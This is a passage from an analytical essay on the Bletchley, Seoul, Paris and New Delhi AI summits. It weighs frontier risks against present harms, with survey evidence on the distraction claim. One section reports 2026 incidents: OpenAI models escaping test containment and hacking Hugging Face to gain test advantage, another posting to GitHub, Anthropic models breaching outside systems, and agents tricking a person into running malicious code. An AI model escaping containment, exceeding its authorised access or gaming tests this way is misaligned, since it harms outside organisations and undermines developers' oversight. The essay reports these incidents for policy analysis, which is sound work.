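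There are two good replies. First, a host can change the guest list without changing the subject. Britain could have invited unions to discuss frontier AI, and a summit on hiring software could still exclude job applicants. Second, a warning may be true even if it suits the people giving it. Price treats attacks on the motives of those who raise an alarm as noise unless they bear on credibility, and notes that independent academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley share the concern. In the *Challenger* case, however, the engineers who warned of the danger were not the managers who wanted to launch. AI companies both give the warnings and want to release the systems, so governments have good reason to take their warnings seriously without letting them design the remedy.

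If campaigners from rich countries drew up a longer list of present harms, it might still leave out what matters most in other countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises the focus on existential risk, but also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate for the global South. Misinformation campaigns in Kenya, for example, caused damage before large language models existed.

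Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council suspected that the focus was convenient for governments. A week after the summit, they wrote that it might be easier to unite 27 countries around vague long-term risks than around divisive problems that seem intractable. A government can express concern about a future model without changing anything, but if it promises to stop discriminatory welfare decisions, it might have to replace its own software. The ease of agreement that Hung values therefore looks less impressive.

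Governments found it just as easy to agree about present harms, which weakens this objection. In the Bletchley declaration they called bias and privacy critically important without promising to change any system. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the attention to existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the text, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. Hall herself, writing with Ben Hawes in *After the Summit*, judged the summit "in many ways a success".

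### Would the same tools serve both?

A third view is that governments need not choose, because frontier and everyday systems require many of the same tools: testing, incident reporting and liability. Price favours dealing with both together, partly because time and money are limited. Marsh thought the Bletchley agreement on testing could help with both, because if companies gave governments access to models before release, this could also help with checking high-risk systems against the EU's standards.

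Frontier models and systems already in use need different kinds of tests. Someone testing a frontier model for misuse looks for the worst it can do, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. Someone testing a hiring tool has to find out how it affects real applicants, by comparing the results for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, in a particular firm. A laboratory that does the first well may lack both the data and the staff for the second. Marsh himself feared that tests for frontier risks would distract from wider audits. After Bletchley, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported that many people saw a long way to go before anyone could confidently assess AI systems for the full range of risks.

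Incident reporting is a more promising shared tool. Harris announced a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, and the OECD runs a public monitor that can record a biased decision or a hacking incident. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (OECD, 2026), covers models breaking into the systems of three organisations this summer. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. The incidents came to light because the developer searched its own records. A job applicant rejected by a program may be just as unaware. Reporting also works best for harms that recur, since people can learn from the early cases, and it would do little about a catastrophe that happens once.

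Liability has a similar limit. The man in Harris's example could show what he had lost and sue the insurer, and the threat of many such claims might make insurers more careful. But no company could pay for a pandemic, and once damages exceed what a company can pay, the threat of larger ones adds little deterrence. For the most severe risks, governments would need rules that apply in advance. Experts on both kinds of risk have good reason to work together because they share tools, but a host would still have to choose which tests and rules to spend time on.

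### Does talk of extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Many critics of Bletchley made the stronger claim that talk of extreme risk distracts people from present harms. Mitchell said such talk had "drowned out" other concerns. A *Nature* editorial that Price criticises compared it to a magician's sleight of hand. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

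The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited the participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. They showed one group five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group saw headlines about immediate risks, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

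Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis also predicts that the same headlines should lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table gives those results.

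| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
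| Impact if they occur (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment allows for the many hypotheses tested, since some will appear to succeed by chance. Only one of the seven results, the fall in perceived impact in the second study, points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. But the third study had no British participants, so it does not quite rule out an effect among Britons.

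Throughout the third study, respondents rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an online commentary, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

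Her caution is right, because a study participant can give high ratings to both job losses and extinction, while a summit host with four slots for risks has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, draws much the same distinction, saying that the experiments weigh against distraction among individuals but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

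The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the summits, shows some evidence of such a choice. The first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks, saying they wanted to complement other assessments, including those of a UN scientific panel. They kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Whether this counts as crowding out depends on how well the other bodies cover the dropped topics, which was also the difficulty with Britain's argument in 2023.

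How people discuss extreme risk probably matters too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, accepts that such discussion could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. Bletchley fits this description only in part. In a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government promised discussion of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, as far as they arose from frontier AI.

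Public pressure does not explain the British agenda very well either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Their results supported earlier evidence that people become more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. If public concern had set the agenda, it would probably have included a session on jobs.

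### What has changed since 2023

Much of the criticism of Bletchley relied on the idea that frontier risks were speculative. This was a fair description of loss of control at the time. The UK government's own background paper for delegates called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", because it would require AI systems to have or gain control over something important, such as military or financial systems. The government had asked outside experts with quite different views, including Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, to review the paper. Over a year later, Anne Bouverot, who was preparing the Paris summit, still saw no evidence that a system could escape human control.

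Official assessments remained fairly reassuring until early 2026. In December 2025, the UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute, the renamed safety institute, had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its tests. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks, though they were improving in relevant areas. They also thought fully autonomous cyber attacks remained limited, because AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

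Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. A day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

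The news prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. In 141,006 test runs where its models could have obtained internet access, it found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had entered an outside organisation's live systems. The models were meant to be hacking a fictional target, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

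In August, the AI Security Institute reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its own tests. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. Eight months earlier, the institute had seen no harmful behaviour in its tests.

These events fell short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. Human error also contributed a good deal to the Anthropic cases, since people had set the models a hacking task and failed to seal the environment. The OpenAI case is harder to explain by human error, because the models went outside the test to get a better result. Still, in all these cases agents crossed boundaries that their developers meant to enforce, and did so on other people's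 computers, so a summit would now be out of date if it treated this behaviour as science fiction.

### Which arguments survive

The objection that frontier risks are speculative is now much weaker for cyber attacks and for agents that exceed their instructions, but it is still more convincing for other severe risks. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence on cyber security vulnerabilities, but noted that evidence on risks from future capabilities relies on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. They also found it hard to judge how far practical obstacles still prevent people from making biological weapons. Several companies had nonetheless added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons.

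Mitchell's objection that policymakers could do little about frontier risks has also weakened, after events at her own employer. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open this month, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. Even so, the prospect of investigations also changes Hall and Ray's objection, because enforcing a rule against a powerful American company is not easy, though agreeing that frontier AI is dangerous may still be.

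Those who want summits to focus on frontier systems have also lost an argument. In 2023, Britain could say that such a summit would fill a gap, but since then governments have set up testing institutes and the EU has gained powers over general-purpose models. Scientists also met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out. A host that wants to avoid duplicating other work would now have to ask what a summit adds on frontier risks, as Britain did about bias.

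The distinction between frontier and deployed systems has become harder to draw. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, and the other was already in public use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, and the Singapore document notes the growing deployment of autonomous agents and safety incidents that affect millions of users. A model can now harm an outside organisation while it is still being tested. The law does not yet fully address this risk, since the AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

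Frontier models now also contribute to many of the broad issues. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness. Access to AI is usually a development issue, but it also mattered for security in the Hugging Face case. The company used a Chinese model on its own machines to respond to the attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI.

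Experts also worry about risks on both sides of the old division. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyber attacks (26.8% of experts), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so these are real preferences, but no risk was chosen by as many as a third of the experts.

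The complaint about representation is still valid. If anything, the incidents of 2026 strengthen it, because the people who ran the hacked organisations had no say in the tests. The complaint about narrow systems is also still valid. A summit on frontier AI can now easily cover jobs, disinformation and faked photographs, since the most capable models affect all of them. But a lender's scoring program or a police force's face-matching software may have no connection with those models, and better control of AI agents would do nothing for the people such software misjudges.

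## How did the Seoul and Paris summits widen the agenda?

The participants at Bletchley wanted a follow-up summit every six months. South Korea and Britain hosted the next one together in May 2024 and billed it as a "mini summit". They kept the Bletchley invitation list, according to CSIS, but widened the agenda. In his opening speech, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea said the summit would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity".

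The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* sets out three priorities: safety, innovation and inclusivity. Governments would reaffirm their commitment to safety and develop a roadmap, emphasise the importance of promoting innovation, and champion the fair sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits. The two additions, innovation and inclusivity, were both about benefits, so a campaigner against biased hiring tools would still have had to make her case mainly under safety, which the British government associated with the most advanced models.

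### The programme in Seoul

Yoon and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of national leaders on the first day. The session's title, "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", suggested a wider discussion, but much of the planned business followed up on Bletchley. The hosts planned to ask a few participants how they were keeping the promises they had made there, and how they were supporting innovation and inclusivity more broadly, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

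Ministers met in person the next day. According to the programme, representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN were due to attend, along with people from industry, universities and civil society. Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired two sessions.

The session on AI safety continued the Bletchley agenda. Participants were to present the work of their national safety institutes and use the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report to discuss risks from current and near-future frontier models.

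The other session, on "sustainability and resilience", was the main change from Bletchley. The hosts reasoned that technical and industrial progress would last only if governments made their societies resilient to AI's worst effects. They listed threats to energy and the environment, effects on the labour market, mass-produced disinformation, and bias. They wanted ministers to consider how organisations deploy AI as well as how companies develop models. These broad harms took up half of the ministers' programme in Seoul, compared with one of the four risk roundtables at Bletchley.

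The AI Global Forum was technically a separate conference, according to CSIS, though it competed with both sessions for delegates' time. South Korea's foreign ministry organised the forum, while the science ministry co-hosted the ministers' meeting with the British.

### Two texts from one summit

The leaders and the ministers issued separate documents, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in full. The table compares them.

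| | Leaders' declaration | Ministers' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 |
| Endorsed by | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
| Structure | Nine paragraphs, with an annex on safety science | Sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity, then next steps |
| Frontier risks | Developers' "particular responsibility" | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
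| Broad issues | Digital divides, cultural and gender diversity, environmental sustainability | Access for small firms, retraining, energy use, help for developing countries |
| Plans for later work | A network for research on AI safety | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |

The ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration with the EU, among them the United States, Japan and France, were the same ten that had backed the testing agreement at Bletchley. Another 17 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, joined them in the ministers' statement.

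The ministers were more specific about frontier risks than the smaller and more like-minded group, which might have seemed likelier to agree on a demanding text. They wrote that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to a non-state group trying to make or acquire chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the French summit.

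The ministers were much less specific about the broad harms. Their statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. They encouraged developers to consider their energy use, for instance by using low-power chips, and welcomed efforts to explore how to retrain workers. They did not mention bias or disinformation, even though both were on the programme for that day's second session, and neither did the leaders. Existing harms therefore got more time at Seoul than at Bletchley but less text, since the Bletchley declaration had included a paragraph on bias and manipulated content.

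Most of the new material in the Seoul documents concerns opportunities. The ministers wanted to use AI in health, education and welfare services, help small firms and universities get access to AI resources, and do joint research with developing countries. Many governments without frontier developers would have good reason to want these measures, but the measures would not protect anyone from a faulty benefits system. Wider use of AI in welfare, which the ministers praised for its efficiency, could even expose more people to errors in their benefits.

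### Did the new topics dilute the series?

In late April 2024, sceptics were already suggesting that Seoul would be a diminished and largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley. In their account for CSIS, Allen and Adamson partly agreed that the summit was diluted. They conceded that attendance and news coverage were lower, but thought this was to be expected of a mini summit. They mainly argued that Seoul had substantive results, since more countries were setting up safety institutes and the leaders had agreed that these institutes should cooperate as a network.

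Governments achieved both results at a summit that also discussed innovation and inclusivity, which is a good answer to the fear that safety would lose out. But both results concerned safety, so we cannot tell from them whether innovation and inclusivity benefited much from being on the agenda.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, described Seoul very differently. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he wrote that the summit had emphasised safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns". That is hard to reconcile with the ministers' programme, although it is more accurate about the summit's firmest plans.

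### Why "Safety" became "Action"

France had chosen a new name for its summit before the Seoul meeting ended, since the leaders' declaration already refers to the "AI Action Summit". French officials had also told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. By July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had reported that France had lowered the priority of misuse and loss of control to promote its own vision for governing AI.

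These dates cast some doubt on two common explanations of the change. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Paris was partly about adapting to political realities after the American election. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Stanford professor Rob Reich pointed to French ambition, the movement for openly released models, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had just matched leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. But Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, and the excitement over DeepSeek came in January 2025, so both events probably affected the mood in Paris more than the plan. Of these explanations, French ambition fits the dates best.

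Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, led the preparations for the Paris summit. In a podcast interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), she said that "safety" tended to focus on risks and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". She chose the word "action" because, after two summits, she wanted to tell people that "you're not just meeting to meet". According to The News International, she told the news agency AFP that the organisers did not want to talk "only about the risks" when there was also a very real opportunity.

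Bouverot also thought that people had become more interested in tangible effects since Bletchley, which took place at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT. She said that nobody could solve every problem, and she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suspected a more commercial motive. Before the summit, he said that playing down safety looked like a way of telling companies that France would not put obligations on them. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, which campaigns about existential risk, thought the summit looked like "a French industry fair". France had an interest in lighter rules. Neuillé recounts that France, with Germany and Italy, had tried to loosen the EU's AI Act during negotiations, arguing that strict provisions could ruin Mistral, the leading French developer.

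Although France wanted the summit to serve a different purpose, it had not abandoned safety as a policy. It issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that addressed AI safety and existential risks, and a week before the summit it announced its own equivalent of a safety institute, INESIA.

### Five themes and a thousand participants

France organised the summit around five themes. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Action Summit*, an entry in an online directory, summarises several of their aims:

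- **Public interest AI:** building open infrastructure, such as shared data and tools, for social, economic and environmental benefit.
- **Future of work:** promoting socially responsible use of AI through continuing talks between employers and workers.
- **Innovation and culture:** helping AI developers work with the whole economy, especially the creative industries.
- **Trust in AI:** strengthening the ways of building trust, on the basis of scientific consensus.
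- **Global governance:** finding points of agreement on how to govern AI, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

The Paris summit's themes covered some broad issues much more explicitly than Seoul's three priorities had. Work had its own theme, although bias and discrimination did not.

The preparations began in the summer of 2024. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that more than 800 people from companies, public bodies, universities and campaign groups took part in contact groups. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* instead reports more than 700 people in five working groups, and consultations with 800 companies and civil society organisations. A steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions oversaw the work.

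The French group on governance, for example, had members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months, according to its chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Britain had also consulted widely before Bletchley, but some of the events took place after it had published the programme. The French groups had more time to influence what their summit discussed.

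Britain had planned for about 100 participants at its summit. The Paris summit, which France co-chaired with India, drew more than 1,000, including several dozen heads of state, according to CSIS. Over 100 countries took part according to the official statement, though the organisers estimated nearly 100 at the opening.

The Paris summit ended a week of events. Scientists met on 6 and 7 February at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and a cultural weekend open to the public followed. On 10 February, governments, companies, researchers, artists and campaigners met for a forum in the Grand Palais, a large exhibition hall. Heads of state and government held a plenary there on 11 February, while thousands of entrepreneurs attended a business day at Station F, a start-up centre.

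Investment was prominent at the Paris summit. Macron announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for Europe. CSIS found that the summit's size made consensus much harder but helped France attract interest from investors. The money would reduce bias in hiring tools or the dangers of frontier models only if investors chose to spend some of it on those problems.

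### Where frontier risks went

The preparations for Paris continued the work from Bletchley and Seoul, and frontier risks kept an official place under the theme of trust. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which took part in the work on that theme, says this work covered the network of safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the companies' Seoul commitments. The network also held its second meeting while delegates were in Paris.

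The main stage featured much less discussion of safety. The agenda did not mention the risk of an AI system escaping human control. The forum's sessions ran in parallel, so a minister who went to a discussion of jobs might miss the one on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in his RUSI commentary that the International AI Safety Report, published less than two weeks earlier, was discussed in "a back room".

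The companies' safety frameworks had an even smaller place in the Paris programme. The companies were due to publish them by the summit, so it was an obvious occasion to compare them. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the programme left out any follow-up. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the participating organisations hastily arranged presentations in hotels around Paris instead. CSIS found that many of the companies had published their frameworks as promised, but that none presented its framework at the summit, and that they used the stage to talk about innovation and show their new products.

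Bouverot did not seek further promises because companies had already made many, and she wanted to make those compatible with one another and with existing regulation. But that would require comparing them, which was also a reason to examine the frameworks publicly. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had warned before the summit that commitments without follow-up might be "just empty words".

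There was also a great deal of discussion at side events outside the official programme. An OECD calendar lists one with panels on cooperation between safety institutes and on safety at frontier laboratories. Campaigners also launched a platform to map major AI risks. According to Stanford HAI, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, noticed that researchers at the side events were engaging seriously with present-day harms, which she contrasted with hypothetical risks. Some of the best discussion of both kinds of harm seems to have taken place away from the leaders.

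### What the opening speaker said about science fiction

Critics of the summit often mention that its organisers dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that delegates heard this "from the opening address", but he does not name or quote the speaker.

Bouverot spoke more mildly at the opening ceremony. She said it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in China Daily, *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). She did not mention existential risk in that sentence. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* has a similar phrase in a passage about making AI less mysterious to the public.

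He may also have meant the keynote speaker, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who has long argued that governments should start from science rather than science fiction. Li said after the summit that governments needed to learn what the technology is.

The critics' interpretation is still fair. Campos and Touzet saw banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Before the summit, Bouverot had explained why the Paris agenda was different by saying that Bletchley had come at "a bit of a science fiction moment". Many delegates would therefore have understood the opening remark as a comment on Bletchley, even though the speaker did not say that extreme risks were imaginary.

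### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave his first foreign address on the second day. He told the leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which was the title of the earlier conference (Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025)).

He made four main points. The first was that the United States would keep its AI technology the best in the world and wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. The second was that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The third was that AI must remain free from ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship. The fourth was that the government would favour growth that helped workers, because AI would make people more productive and never replace them.

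Vance argued that restrictions would protect the leading companies, since small firms find it hard to pay for compliance. He cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said had led some firms to block European users. Some participants at the events before Bletchley had also worried that restrictions would favour the leading companies. This concern is reasonable for rules that apply to every firm, but less so for rules that apply only to the few companies able to build frontier models.

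His speech was also hostile to parts of the broad agenda. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for making companies police "so-called misinformation", one of the harms on the ministers' programme in Seoul. He was also confident that AI would not replace people, which left the summit's theme on work with little purpose. Christy Hoffman, the general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, took a very different view in a message prepared for the day before. She wrote that, even by modest projections, AI would displace many millions of people within five years, as reported in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*.

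### The statement and the two refusals

The signatories in Paris wanted to make AI more accessible, trustworthy and sustainable, to encourage innovation without concentrating the market, to shape the future of work for the better, and to coordinate international governance. They announced a platform and incubator for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

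The Paris statement still addresses safety, though Caroli's account for CSIS might suggest otherwise. In the full version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, and "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. But they do not mention frontier AI, loss of control, or biological or cyber attacks, and they do not include the proposals on risk thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready.

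The text is not much stronger on the harms of systems already in use. The signatories promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, and they mentioned human rights and gender equality, but not bias, discrimination or automated decisions about welfare. Their clearest additions concern energy and work, though they overstated the novelty when they wrote that a summit had discussed AI and energy "for the first time". Energy had been on the ministers' programme in Seoul, although Paris gave it much more attention.

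The United States did not immediately explain why it would not sign, Reuters reported. CSIS says it reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, they wanted to exclude topics from both sides of the dispute over summit agendas. The final text has nothing on existential risk, but it refers repeatedly to the UN and to sustainability.

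Britain objected to what the declaration left out, while the reported American objection was mostly to what it contained. A British government spokesperson told the *Guardian* that the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The spokesperson also said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cyber security, so it was not rejecting the broad agenda as such.

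Campos and Touzet thought Britain's refusal could mean it was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. That is possible, but Downing Street also gave a less specific reason, saying that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives" in its national interest.

### How many signed?

Published counts of the signatories differ, mainly because some include regional bodies and others were probably taken at different times. The Canadian list has 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries (including the Vatican), the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gives 58 countries on the day.

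Climate Action, a sustainability organisation, lists 61 countries and the same two regional bodies, for a total of 63 signatories. Three more countries had probably joined by then. The 61 "countries and regional blocs" in the CSIS account may be an intermediate count, or the later count of countries, mislabelled. HCAMag uses both 60 and 64 in one article. The most defensible figures are therefore 58 countries on the day and 61 later, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

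Six of the 27 countries that had endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul are missing from the Canadian list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process, besides the United Kingdom and the United States, had refused to sign. The list alone is not enough to confirm this, because a missing government may only have needed more time.

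### A correction or a missed opportunity?

In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI systems would have abilities comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks such as biological weapons and autonomous AI, and on disruption of the labour market.

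Amodei asked for more than a return to the Bletchley programme. He wanted governments to measure AI's economic effects, using much greater resources than a company has, and to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which goes further than voluntary promises. His wish for democracies to stay ahead in AI is harder to separate from his company's interests, since policies to that end would favour American developers over Chinese ones.

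Yoshua Bengio also thought the Paris summit had missed its chance to make leaders take major risks more seriously. Russell objected, "You cannot have innovation without safety." MacCarthy reports that Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the statement, complained that the summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

Ó hÉigeartaigh made perhaps the most damaging criticism, that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too. If he was right, Paris did not simply replace one kind of risk with another. OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built in their countries than in safety. The executives had their own reasons to emphasise this, but it fits the investment announcements.

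Those who welcomed the change had different hopes for it. MacCarthy considered existential risks far-fetched and was glad governments turned away from them. But he counted biological weapons and cyber attacks among the "real and urgent risks", and wanted testing institutes to examine bias as well. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who took part in the summit, found the chance to discuss what people want from AI "like a breath of fresh air" (Acemoglu (2025)). Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, took a view closer to Vance's, telling the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

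The case for seeing Paris as a correction is strongest on work and energy. No unions were on Bletchley's guest list, but Hoffman was on the programme in Paris. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, thought the debate about making AI itself sustainable had become a lasting part of international politics (Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*). MacCarthy had hoped that governments would concentrate on the serious risks of today's models, but there was little about biological weapons, cyber attacks or bias in either the programme or the statement.

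Some people who favoured a broader summit were also disappointed. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from existential threats but still called the result a missed opportunity. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Euronews (2025) that the summit should have said more about inequality, including fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and access to computing power in the global South. Campaigners had also called Bletchley a missed opportunity, for nearly the opposite reason to Amodei's.

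The shortage of results worried some governments. European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that countries could concentrate on existing commitments through the UN and the Global Partnership on AI.

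## What place did safety have at the New Delhi summit of 2026?

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, safety was the subject of one of the seven working groups, several panels and three sentences in the declaration. India, the first host from the Global South (the mostly lower-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. DW reported that speakers repeatedly argued that a country leads in AI through the practical difference it makes, however powerful the models it builds.

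The organisers mostly used "impact" to mean economic and social development. They promoted uses of AI in farming, health care, education and government, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The essays mostly welcome this change, although they criticise some of the results. Carnegie India advised one of the working groups, so its authors are not entirely outside observers.

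### Seven themes

India arranged the programme under three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or themes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India chaired a working group on each theme, with co-chairs from abroad. The table shows what each group dealt with and which voluntary initiatives governments listed in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade.

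| Theme | Main concern | Voluntary initiatives in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Affordable access to what countries need to build and use AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
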